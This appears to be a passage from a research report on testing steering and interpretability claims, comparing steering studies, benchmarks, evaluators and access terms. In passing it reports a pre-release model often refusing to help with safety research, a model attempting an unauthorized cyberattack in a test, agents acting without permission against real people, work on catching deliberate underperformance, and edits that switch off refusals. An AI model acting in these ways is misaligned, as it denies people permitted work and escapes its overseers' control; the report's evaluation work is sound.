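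The control supports the same conclusion about the concepts whether the flips came from chance or from the edits disturbing the model. But the second run matters for what an evaluator can say about the model. This experiment doesn't support the claim that any edit disturbs Steerling-8B, which would be a serious criticism.

### The same cases on an ordinary model

Basu and colleagues also tried other methods on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba without a concept bottleneck. Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe trained on its hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982. The researchers subtracted the 45% detection rate from the AUC, expressed as 98.2%, and described the result as a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

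An AUC and a detection rate are different quantities, so subtracting one from the other doesn't mean much. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe was right in 96% of the cases and Qwen's answers in 70%. The gap is wide, but the probe may have used a shortcut, because most hazards come from the physician-written half and most harmless cases from the real messages. A probe that only recognized which half a text came from would be right in 80% of the cases and reach an AUC of 0.83. The actual probe did better, but it already reached an AUC of 0.96 in the lowest layer, where word choice may be enough. Training and testing it only on the physician-written half would show how much of its success comes from detecting hazards.

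The parser also undercounted Qwen's correct answers. It recognized "call your doctor" but not "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined parser, Qwen's detection rate rose from 0.451 to 0.729, so about half of the answers first counted as misses were correct but worded differently than the parser expected.

This flaw could bias the measured effect of steering, because a steering vector that only changed "contact the provider" to "call your doctor" would be counted as correcting a miss. The researchers argue that there is no bias because the flaw affects steered and unsteered answers equally, but that would be true if steering didn't change the wording.

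With this in mind, here is how the steering methods did on Qwen, as scored by the original parser:

| Method | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections spoiled (of 65) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, at either strength | 0 | 0 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 | 4 |

The SAE result shows little about SAEs in general. The researchers trained theirs on 62,662 tokens from the same 400 cases, fewer than four tokens for each of its 16,384 features. On average 1,455 features were active on each token, which isn't very sparse. Clamping 20 features changed no outputs, and the researchers concluded that later layers had compensated. But clamping random features also changed nothing, even though the method replaces the hidden states with an imperfect reconstruction, which should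 have altered at least a few answers. An evaluator would check that the edit reached the model before accepting that explanation.

The steering vector, which was the difference of means between caught and missed hazards in layer 23, did better. At strength 5 it caught a net 10 more hazards, while the random direction caught a net 6 fewer. At strength 10 it corrected 19 misses and turned 4 detections into misses, but the researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength.

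The vector was tested on the same 144 hazards used to build it, which favours the vector. The paper also doesn't report how often the steered model flagged a hazard in harmless cases. This matters because a vector that made Qwen recommend a doctor to everybody would also correct many misses and spoil few correct detections.

### When outsiders don't follow the developer's instructions

Guide Labs could reasonably object that Basu and colleagues didn't give Steerling-8B a fair chance. They tested a base model, which had learned to continue text but had no training in following instructions, as Nguyen had said in February. They asked it to act as a triage assistant, and its near-useless alarms suggest that it wasn't really doing the task. If its decisions were close to random, there was hardly a decision process for the concepts to correct. The chat version came later, when *Introducing Clarity*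 (Plant and Guo, 2026) offered it in June by invitation only.

The complaint about the steering method is only partly fair. Madsen and colleagues amplify a concept below the concept module, so that later layers can respond, whereas Basu and colleagues overrode its activation in the module itself. However, Basu and colleagues did so with `steer_known`, a function Guide Labs supplied for this purpose. Guide Labs told users to set a concept to 2.0 to amplify it and to −1.0 to suppress it, but they stayed between 0 and 1.

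The study's suppression method was close to the official one at the time. Nguyen had demonstrated suppression by removing a concept's contribution inside the module, which is what setting it to 0 does. The current recommendation appeared in the technical report five months after the study. In June, the code page for Guide Labs' *Steerling* had no steering instructions, with a walkthrough promised "in the next few weeks".

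The researchers wrongly describe the 33,732 labelled concepts as a medical library, although Guide Labs built the library from general web text, code, mathematics and academic writing. This error doesn't invalidate the counts, but it may have led the researchers to expect the concepts to cover more than they do.

Their explanation of the failure is also weak. They infer from the many near-zero activations that the concepts contribute very little to the model's output. But 0.08% of 33,732 is about 27 active concepts per case, which might be plenty for a short message about a drug interaction. They add that the chosen concepts were about equally active in caught and missed hazards (0.053 against 0.051). If chance largely decided which hazards the model caught, we would expect no difference.

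Outside evaluators will often face this problem, because the developer knows its model better and can always name a setting the evaluators should have used. Calling a model steerable can mean that users can steer it with the tools and instructions they received, or that it can be steered by the best available method. A test of the users' tools is relevant to the first claim even if the developer has a better method in-house, but a test with other settings can't refute the second. Basu and colleagues provide some evidence against the first claim and almost none against the second.

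An evaluator can prepare for the objection by first repeating one of the developer's own demonstrations, such as Nguyen's example in which the model stops mentioning tenancy law. If the demonstration works in the evaluator's setup and the triage test still fails, the setup is probably not to blame. If the demonstration fails too, the fault may be in the software. For instance, if the software computed the remainder after the override instead of before it, the edit would cancel out exactly. The evaluator should also record the version of the software and the instructions, and run the documented method alongside the recommended one. Otherwise the developer could change its recommendation after every failure, and no result would count against the claim.

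Three findings are still supported. The base model can't do this triage task. Even with the refined parser, it caught only 43% of hazards and raised a false alarm in 33% of harmless cases. Overriding activations with values from 0 to 1 produced no evidence that the chosen concepts work better than random ones. On Qwen, a steering vector beat a random direction at strength 5, though the number of false alarms it caused is unknown. The evidence doesn't support the 53-point gap or the paper's suggestion that the results point to a fundamental limit of steering.

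### Moving words in a miniature model

Barbiero and colleagues measured how Steerling-8B's final hidden state shifts when the input changes slightly, then calculated how much of that shift they could express through changes in the activations of labelled concepts. They could express nearly all of it with the 500 or so most active concepts, about 1.5% of the total. They conclude that the labelled concepts account for most of the model's predictions.

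This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Steerling-8B computes the activations from the hidden state, so a large enough set of them will track almost any change in the hidden state, whatever the concepts mean. Five hundred random readouts might do just as well, but this test, too, lacks a random control like the one that determined how to interpret the triage results.

For the steering experiment, Barbiero and colleagues trained a "Steerling-like" model on simple children's stories. It had 6 million parameters, less than a thousandth of Steerling-8B's size, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. They suppressed or injected groups of related concepts and measured the total probability of the words associated with each group, over 64 samples. Suppression reduced this probability to close to zero. Injection raised it to about the level of a plain concept bottleneck without a remainder,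 in which switching the concepts fully on had more than doubled it.

Of the four interpretable designs the researchers compared, the Steerling-like model showed the sharpest contrast between suppression and injection, but concept edits had the weakest average effect on its next word. The researchers attribute this weak effect to the edit having to pass through the rest of the network first. The near-zero result for suppression may also be partly due to the method. If they followed the technical report's recipe, part of it directly lowers the logits of the words they were counting.

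The paper's ties to Guide Labs look minor. The researchers thank Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Giang Nguyen, who co-wrote the technical report, for feedback on a draft. No author lists Guide Labs as an employer, and the funding came mainly from Swiss, Belgian and European public bodies and foundations. The researchers also propose a rival design, which outperformed the Steerling-like model on fluency and on the effect of concept edits, so any incentive they had to bias the results probably didn't favour Guide Labs.

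### How both results can be true

The two steering experiments used different models and different edits, so their results could differ for many reasons. But even within one model, steering could easily change the words the model produces without correcting its decisions.

A steering vector can make medical words more likely by pushing in the same direction every time, but to correct triage decisions it has to raise the alarm in hazards and leave harmless cases alone. Without steering, Steerling-8B caught 51 hazards and correctly cleared 178 harmless cases, so it was right in 229 of 400 cases. If steering made words of alarm more likely everywhere and raised both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate by 20 percentage points, the model would catch about 80 hazards but clear only about 127 harmless cases, and would be right in about 207. An evaluator who counted only alarm words or corrected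 misses would call this a success, even though the model made fewer correct decisions.

Concepts are also mostly topics. "Drug interactions" would be active both in a message about a dangerous combination of medicines and in a harmless question about the same medicines. Turning it up makes the model write more about drug interactions but doesn't add a judgement about which combination is dangerous. Injecting the direction into earlier layers might let the model work that out, but neither experiment tested this.

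No further outside test of Steerling-8B's behaviour seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) redraws the architecture as a diagram with matching code but doesn't test the model's behaviour. That leaves Guide Labs' main steering claim, that injecting a concept into Steerling-8B makes the text express it, without a published outside test. Guide Labs doesn't seem to have replied publicly to Basu and colleagues.

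## Choosing an evaluator and agreeing on access, funding and publication

Basu and colleagues could test Steerling-8B without asking Guide Labs because anyone can download its weights. Testing a closed model, whose weights are not public, requires an agreement with the developer, who will usually want a say in who tests it and what they publish. Evaluators with both the access and the relevant experience are also hard to find. The organizations that developers admit mostly test how models behave, while much of the published testing of steering comes from university groups, which rarely get access to a closed model's internals.

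### Who has worked with model internals

University researchers have the best record on steering. Braun and colleagues, for example, showed how often steering vectors push the output the wrong way. Academics can usually publish what they like, and grants pay for much of their work. But they can seldom promise a result by a fixed date, and many have a method of their own to promote. (Some authors of steering benchmarks have entered their own method in the ranking.)

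The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to combining this skill with access. It is a government organization, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, the most capable models of their time. The report lists six methods, from question sets to trials with human users, and all of them measure what a model does or how it affects people.

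AISI sometimes gets models before release. In another test of behaviour, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues had four models work as coding assistants in a simulated AI lab. The researchers found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, but a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with it. AISI's Model Transparency Team studies how well people can see what models are doing, and AISI has repeated a developer's steering experiment on other models. UK AISI's list of updates, which runs to October 2026, also includes a comparison of ten methods for catching a model that underperforms on purpose, but no test of a developer's claim that its model is interpretable.

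The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its best-known evaluations concern capabilities and security, such as a joint assessment with AISI of the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union. The network is a forum for sharing methods and doesn't run tests for hire. Its first guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers automatically graded tests, mostly of capabilities. It doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results, which are the hard parts of evaluating steering. But its recommendation that evaluators check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample also applies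 to steering.

Among the non-profits, METR has had some of the deepest access. METR's home page lists past partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but the work it presents is about what AI agents can do and how well companies monitor them. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, used to work more on model internals. According to Apollo Research (2024), its interpretability team published three papers in the organization's first year, and the organization was starting to explore tests for deception that use the model's internals. Eleos AI studies whether AI systems could have welfare, and has investigated whether models can report on their own internal states. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on how AI auditing should be organized and doesn't seem to have tested any developer's interpretability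 claim.

Companies have plenty of skill but more conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four organizations, including Goodfire, whose main business is interpretability. An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company with access to some of its internal systems. Goodfire will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, which makes this the closest recent assignment to the subject of this report. However, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, reports that Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

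Gray Swan sells security testing and runs contests in which people try to make models misbehave. Its founders have done well-known research on steering through hidden states, but its public evaluations test behaviour. One founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so Gray Swan would need to disclose that if it tested a model from OpenAI or a competitor.

| Evaluator | Work on model internals | Access to closed models | Main drawback for testing steering claims |
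|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Much of the published testing of steering | Rare | Little money or staff; may favour their own methods |
| UK AISI | Some, including a repeated steering experiment | Yes, sometimes before release | Focuses on national security; depends on developers' consent |
| CAISI | Mainly tests capabilities and security | Yes | Government priorities decide what it tests |
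| METR | Mainly tests behaviour | Yes | Would need to bring in specialists |
| Apollo Research | Earlier interpretability research | Yes | Now concentrates on deception |
| Eleos AI | A study of introspection | Some | Small, with a different subject |
| AVERI | None known | None known | Works on auditing itself |
| Goodfire | Its main business | Yes | Financial ties to the industry |
| Gray Swan | Founders' earlier research | Yes | Sells services to developers |

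Steerling-8B's weights are public, so a university group with experience in steering is the obvious choice to evaluate it. AISI also has the skill, but an institute concerned with national security is unlikely to prioritize a model of this size from a small company. For a closed model, the best option may be a team that combines people from an organization that already has access with academics who have published failures of steering as well as successes.

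### What each level of access can test

An evaluator's access determines which claims they can test: that a property can be read from the model, that the model uses it, or that steering with it gives reliable control.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What this can test |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Try the product's own controls and compare them with prompts | Control and reliability, for the concepts and strengths on offer |
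| Output probabilities | Measure small shifts; mask words in the prompt | The same, with fewer runs; whether highlighted prompt words mattered |
| Hidden states, read-only | Train probes; look up which texts activate a concept | Whether a property is readable and a label fits |
| Right to edit hidden states | Remove or add any direction, including a random one | Whether the model uses a property; control and reliability |
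| Weights | All of the above on the evaluator's own machines | The same, plus whether the developer's software does what its documentation describes |
| Training data and concept labels | Compare labels with passages; look for test concepts in the training data | Whether labels are right; tracing to training data; steering on new concepts |

An evaluator who sees only the output text can test steering if the product lets users amplify concepts, as Guide Labs' Clarity does. The evaluator can also amplify an unrelated concept as a comparison. But the evaluator can't tell how the product produces the effect. If a user amplifies "tenancy law", the product might add a hidden "write about tenancy law" to the prompt, and the text would look much the same as if it had amplified the concept inside the model.

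An evaluator who can see output probabilities needs far fewer runs. Suppose steering raises the probability of "tenant" from 38% to 41%. An evaluator who sees only text needs about 2,100 answers with steering and as many without it before the difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance. With output probabilities, one run of each gives both numbers. Basu and colleagues could have avoided much of the noise in their results by prompting Steerling-8B for a one-word answer and recording its probability.

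The right to edit matters most, because without it the evaluator can't show that the model uses a property. Developers can limit this right to the concepts on their own list. That is enough to test the product, but the evaluator can't compare the developer's direction for "tenancy law" with a random direction or an ordinary difference of means. The agreement should therefore let the evaluator supply any direction, at any strength, in each layer that the claim covers.

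A developer can allow this without handing over the weights. The evaluator sends the directions, and the developer runs the model and returns the text and probabilities. The evaluator has to rely on the developer to make the edits correctly, but simple checks can catch some mistakes. An edit at strength zero should change nothing. An edit to the last hidden state, just before the output layer, should shift the logits in proportion to its strength. In the keys example, the gap between the logits for "tenant" and "buyer" shifts by 0.5 at strength 0.5 and by 1.0 at strength 1. The evaluator can calculate this gap from the two probabilities without seeing the logits.

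For open-weight models, two shared services reduce the cost of access. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University and funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models for researchers, who send code that reads or edits the hidden states. This matters for the largest models, because a model with 405 billion parameters takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, far more than one graphics card can hold. Steerling-8B takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a single good card. Neuronpedia, a website, lets people look up SAE features of certain open-weight models, see the texts that activate them, and steer with them in the browser. This is a quick way to check whether a feature's name is plausible, but the site covers only models for which somebody has uploaded features. Neither service gives outsiders access to the internals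 of a closed model unless the developer cooperates.

Some evaluators want access to much more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still developing the model or using it internally. That is a good argument about safety, but most tests of whether users can steer the released model require only that model's weights and concept labels.

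### Terms to settle before testing

An agreement should begin with the claims to be tested. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that evaluators can't verify much until companies make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building each assessment around verifying or falsifying specific claims. This is easier with steering than with catastrophic risk. For example, a team can test in a few weeks whether amplifying a labelled concept beats amplifying a random direction of the same size for at least 80% of concepts.

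Neither the developer nor the evaluator should choose which concepts are tested. Before mid-training, steering failed for about a third of Steerling-8B's concepts, yet its developer, Guide Labs, could easily have listed 100 for which it worked. A random draw of 100 would have included about 33 failures, give or take 9. The developer first freezes the model, for example by publishing a digital fingerprint of the weights. The evaluator then draws the concepts using a random number that neither side controls, such as the result of a public lottery.

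Pre-registering a test means depositing a dated plan with a third party before seeing any results. The plan should contain the rule for drawing concepts, the prompts, the rule for choosing the steering strength, the judge model, the controls and the threshold for failure. The developer should review the settings and raise any objections at this stage, so that it can't claim after a bad result that other settings would have worked better. But it shouldn't see the prompts or the drawn concepts before it freezes the model, since it could train on them. The evaluator can still try other things later if the report labels them as additions.

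The open letter in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) rules out any payment that depends on the findings, and any other significant business between the evaluator and the company. Some evaluators refuse payment altogether. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the non-profit lab Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its six-week project there, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Free computing is still worth money, and the company can withdraw it. A common fund that developers pay into but don't control would be better. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both fund and accredit evaluators.

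OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who joins the project and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but a company could use the same power to keep out its strongest critics. The agreement should require a written reason for each rejection, and the evaluator should publish the number of rejections.

**Conflicts of interest.** The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs, publishes AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman points out that its employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It leaves out people who have just quit, recent consultants and anyone with a job offer. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic in 2026 was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the correct answer on the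 checklist was still "No". METR disclosed the talks itself, which the checklist didn't require. The journal PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. An agreement on steering tests could use the same period and also cover job talks, shares held by close relatives, and any steering method that a team member has invented or sells.

The developer should get a fixed time, such as two weeks, to point out errors in the draft. The evaluator should then publish the report and the developer's reply, even if the developer disagrees with the report. Transluce has editorial control over its report on OpenAI, except that OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also gets the unredacted findings.

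Under the terms of Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, which is a useful limit. However, Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the same terms, if an engineer told an evaluator of steering claims that the launch examples were the best of several hundred, the evaluator couldn't publish this without such confirmation. The evaluator should ask for such facts in writing at the start, as part of the developer's evidence.

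**Legal protection.** Experts at a workshop described by Stanford HAI called for legal protection for outside evaluators, and the AI Evaluator Forum, in its letter, asks for safeguards against retaliatory lawsuits. Many terms of service forbid reverse engineering, which could plausibly include trying to work out what a model's internal numbers mean. The agreement should therefore state that testing in line with the plan doesn't violate the developer's terms. An evaluator who downloads the weights of an open-weight model normally doesn't need such a clause, but should still read the licence.

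Even good terms help only if they are public. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce had already written that its access wasn't comparable to an employee's. It also promised to report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. An evaluator of steering claims should do the same. If the developer refused edits to the lower layers, readers need to know that to judge a result from the upper ones.

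### What Anthropic removed from METR's assessment

METR's 2026 work at Anthropic shows how a right to redact can affect an outside report. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

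METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by stating that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and that METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

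These terms left METR free to share its main conclusions about risk, some of which were unwelcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

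The terms were much less useful to readers who want to check the verdict. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and nobody outside the two organizations can check whether a different one fits better. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, which may be good, without seeing that evidence.

Redaction could damage a report on steering even more, because the conclusion can depend on a single control. If Guide Labs had been able to remove the result for random concepts from the study by Basu and colleagues, readers would have seen a modest success. The evaluator could have written that the missing evidence mattered, but readers can easily overlook a sentence like that.

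An agreement about steering should therefore list what the developer can't redact:

- how many concepts the evaluator drew and how many it tested
- the score for each concept, under a code name if necessary
- the scores for random directions, for plain prompting and for a second run without steering
- every request for access that the developer refused

The developer could still remove harmful text, the layer it edits and details of its training data. Without knowing the layer, others couldn't repeat the test exactly, but they could see whether steering beat the controls and how often it failed.

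### When the developer publishes the findings

Developers sometimes publish outside evaluators' findings in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 includes a contribution from AISI. In the May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version and advised against releasing it. So a developer may well publish criticism of its own model, and far more people read system cards than most evaluators' websites.

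The developer still decides what goes into the card, how much space the finding gets and what appears next to it. A sentence such as "an external team confirmed that steering works" could be based on tests of 5 concepts or 500. The evaluator should keep the right to publish its full report on the same day as the card, and to approve any summary that carries its name. AISI also publishes independently. Besides the study by Souly and colleagues, it released an investigation in October 2026 into why Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorized cyberattack during one of AISI's tests.

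### What the law requires

No law that applies in late 2026 seems to set a test for claims that a model is interpretable or steerable. The closest rules are in the European Union's AI Act, which lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can do this to check compliance when the developer's documents aren't enough, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. That seems broad enough to cover hidden states, although the Act doesn't mention them. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

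The Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, goes further on outside evaluators. Signatories promise that both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators will test models with systemic risk. They can skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code also requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes in its guide. After release, signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access, not to retaliate against them for testing in good faith, and not to delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases. An evaluator could copy the promises on retaliation and publication into any agreement.

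What makes an evaluator qualified is less clear. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop that the EU's AI Office held on this question.

None of this is likely to apply to Steerling-8B. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is 6 operations per parameter per token, so training 8 billion parameters on 1.35 trillion tokens takes about 6.5 × 10^22 operations, roughly 1/150 of that threshold. This is also below 10^23, the figure the Commission uses as a guide to whether a model counts as general-purpose.

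The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, come closer to covering interpretability. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for the organizations that use them to interpret the output. People can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that seriously affects them. But the Act doesn't require anyone to show that an explanation names the concepts that produced the output. A bank could buy a model because the vendor promises exact explanations, then pass on labels that nobody has tested.

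In the United States, outside testing of frontier models depends mostly on voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions one, a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to test claims about interpretability. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for more outside testing.

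Advertising law could cover these claims without any new rule. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims about a product, and expects companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the detector was 53% accurate on general text in independent testing. In the EU, courts and authorities can require a company to prove the factual claims it makes to consumers.

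Whether this works for steering claims depends on their wording. "Understandable" may be too vague to be false, but an evaluator can test the specific claim that users can amplify any of 33,732 concepts. An outside result would be useful evidence, especially if the company had received it and kept advertising the claim. However, regulators have many claims to pursue that do more harm, and Guide Labs published its own failures in the technical report, which would count in its favour. Advertising law is more likely to matter for a company that sells an "interpretable" model for medicine or lending and has no tests to support that description.

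### Objections and replies

**Security.** Every outsider with access gives attackers another way in, and evaluators have had security incidents themselves. METR (2026) reports that in March attackers stole a key for public models and used up credits, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an exposed endpoint. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but called both incidents near misses. In 2026 AISI also disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted without permission against real people and organizations.

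These are real reasons to limit what evaluators can take away, but steering tests need much less than the projects that METR and AISI run. The weights can stay on the developer's machines, and the model only has to write text, without tools or an internet connection. Steering adds its own risk, because an edit can switch off a model's refusals. A developer may therefore reasonably keep concepts such as explosives out of the random draw, provided it names the excluded categories and the evaluator reports how many concepts they contain.

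The layer, the training recipe and the source of the labels may be trade secrets worth money to competitors, but most of the scores are not, and a company that advertises steering has already chosen to discuss it publicly. If the method has to stay secret, the developer can let a second evaluator repeat the test under the same confidentiality terms. The public still couldn't check the result, but a mistake or a biased choice by the first team would be less likely to go unnoticed.

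Computing is cheap for an open-weight model of Steerling-8B's size. A test with 100 concepts, 20 prompts, 5 strengths and 3 conditions (the developer's direction, a random direction and a prompt) requires at most 30,000 short texts, which a single graphics card could probably generate within days. Staff time costs more, because people have to check the judge model's scores by hand, and a careful study might take two researchers several months. The total is small compared with the price of training a large model but significant for a start-up, which is another argument for a common fund. Tech Policy Press published a proposal to model such funding on Germany's TÜV, the independent inspection bodies that grew out of steam boiler safety.

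**There are too few skilled evaluators.** The teams are small. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Companies also compete for the same specialists and can pay them more. But testing a steering claim takes less specialised skill than inventing a steering method. The evaluator has to add a vector, run the controls and count the failures, which a graduate student with some experience in machine learning can learn to do. Statistical judgement may be scarcer. The study by Basu and colleagues lacked a second run, a flaw in experimental design that an evaluator could spot without knowing about concept bottlenecks.

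An evaluator that depends on a company for future access has a reason to soften its criticism. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address this, because evaluators can worry about losing access even if the company never threatens them. METR's experience is some evidence that an evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access. METR (2026) concluded in May that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion, and Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access from August. But this evidence leaves out evaluators that companies never invited, and Anthropic gains credibility from a critic whose overall verdict on risk is mild.

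Developers can weaken the incentive by promising several years of access regardless of the first report's findings, and by giving more than one group access. The problem mostly disappears for open-weight models, because evaluators don't need the developer to grant them access.

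## Choosing concepts, prompts and comparison methods for a steering benchmark

An evaluator has to choose which concepts to steer, which prompts to use, and which other methods to compare. These choices can change a score as much as a better steering method would. On Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, difference-of-means steering vectors earned 12% of the possible points in one benchmark and 50% in another.

### How AxBench works

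The lower score comes from *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, which has become a common reference point for research on steering. It compares many methods on the same concepts:

1. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts from the labels that a language model had written for SAE features.
2. For each concept, a language model wrote 144 training examples, half with the concept and half without. Methods that need examples learn from these.
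3. For each concept, the researchers drew 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of everyday requests to chatbots. The instructions have nothing to do with the concept.
4. The model answered each instruction at 14 steering strengths. Five instructions served to pick the best strength for that concept, and only the other five counted towards the score.
5. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The combined score is 0 if any of the three is 0.

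Instructions unrelated to the steered concept make it easier to see what steering adds. In a test of this kind, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026, *Steering LLMs?*) turned up an SAE feature for alcohol and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the reader to drink responsibly. If they had asked about wine, the model would probably have mentioned alcohol even without steering.

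The split in step 4 prevents a large error. Suppose that all 14 strengths work equally well and that scores vary from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.7. With five answers per strength, the best of the 14 averages will be about 0.5 points too high by chance. On a scale from 0 to 2, that would be enough to make a poor method look decent. Scoring the chosen strength on fresh instructions removes this bias.

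AxBench's second task is detection, in which a method has to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't. The score is the AUC.

### What AxBench found

The table shows the main results on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma-2, averaged over two layers of each model. LoRA finetunes a model by training a small set of added weights. LoReFT instead trains small edits to the hidden states.

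| Method | Steering, 2B (0 to 2) | Steering, 9B (0 to 2) | Detection, 2B (AUC) | Detection, 9B (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | | |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | | |
| ReFT-r1 (new in AxBench) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
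| SAE feature picked with the training examples | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Prompting came first, although its lead over LoReFT was tiny on the smaller model. SAEs did poorly even though every concept came from the label of an SAE feature, which gave them an advantage. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but the worst in the table for steering towards them.

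On AxBench, a classifier that only counts words detected concepts with an AUC of about 0.91. Most of the benchmark's concepts are therefore easy to recognize from vocabulary, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the labels are shallow. A high score on AxBench is mostly evidence that a method can make a model bring up a topic.

Wu and colleagues also entered a method of their own, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction per concept from the training examples. Some of them had also worked on LoReFT, another method in the comparison. Plain prompting beat both methods, so the benchmark was not obviously set up to make them win. But benchmark designers also choose the data each method receives, and providing 144 labelled examples per concept suits a method that learns from labelled examples. Wu and colleagues also tuned their settings on 10 concepts that overlap with the test set. This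 hardly matters with 500 concepts, but an outside evaluator should keep tuning and test concepts separate and should not have its own method in the comparison.

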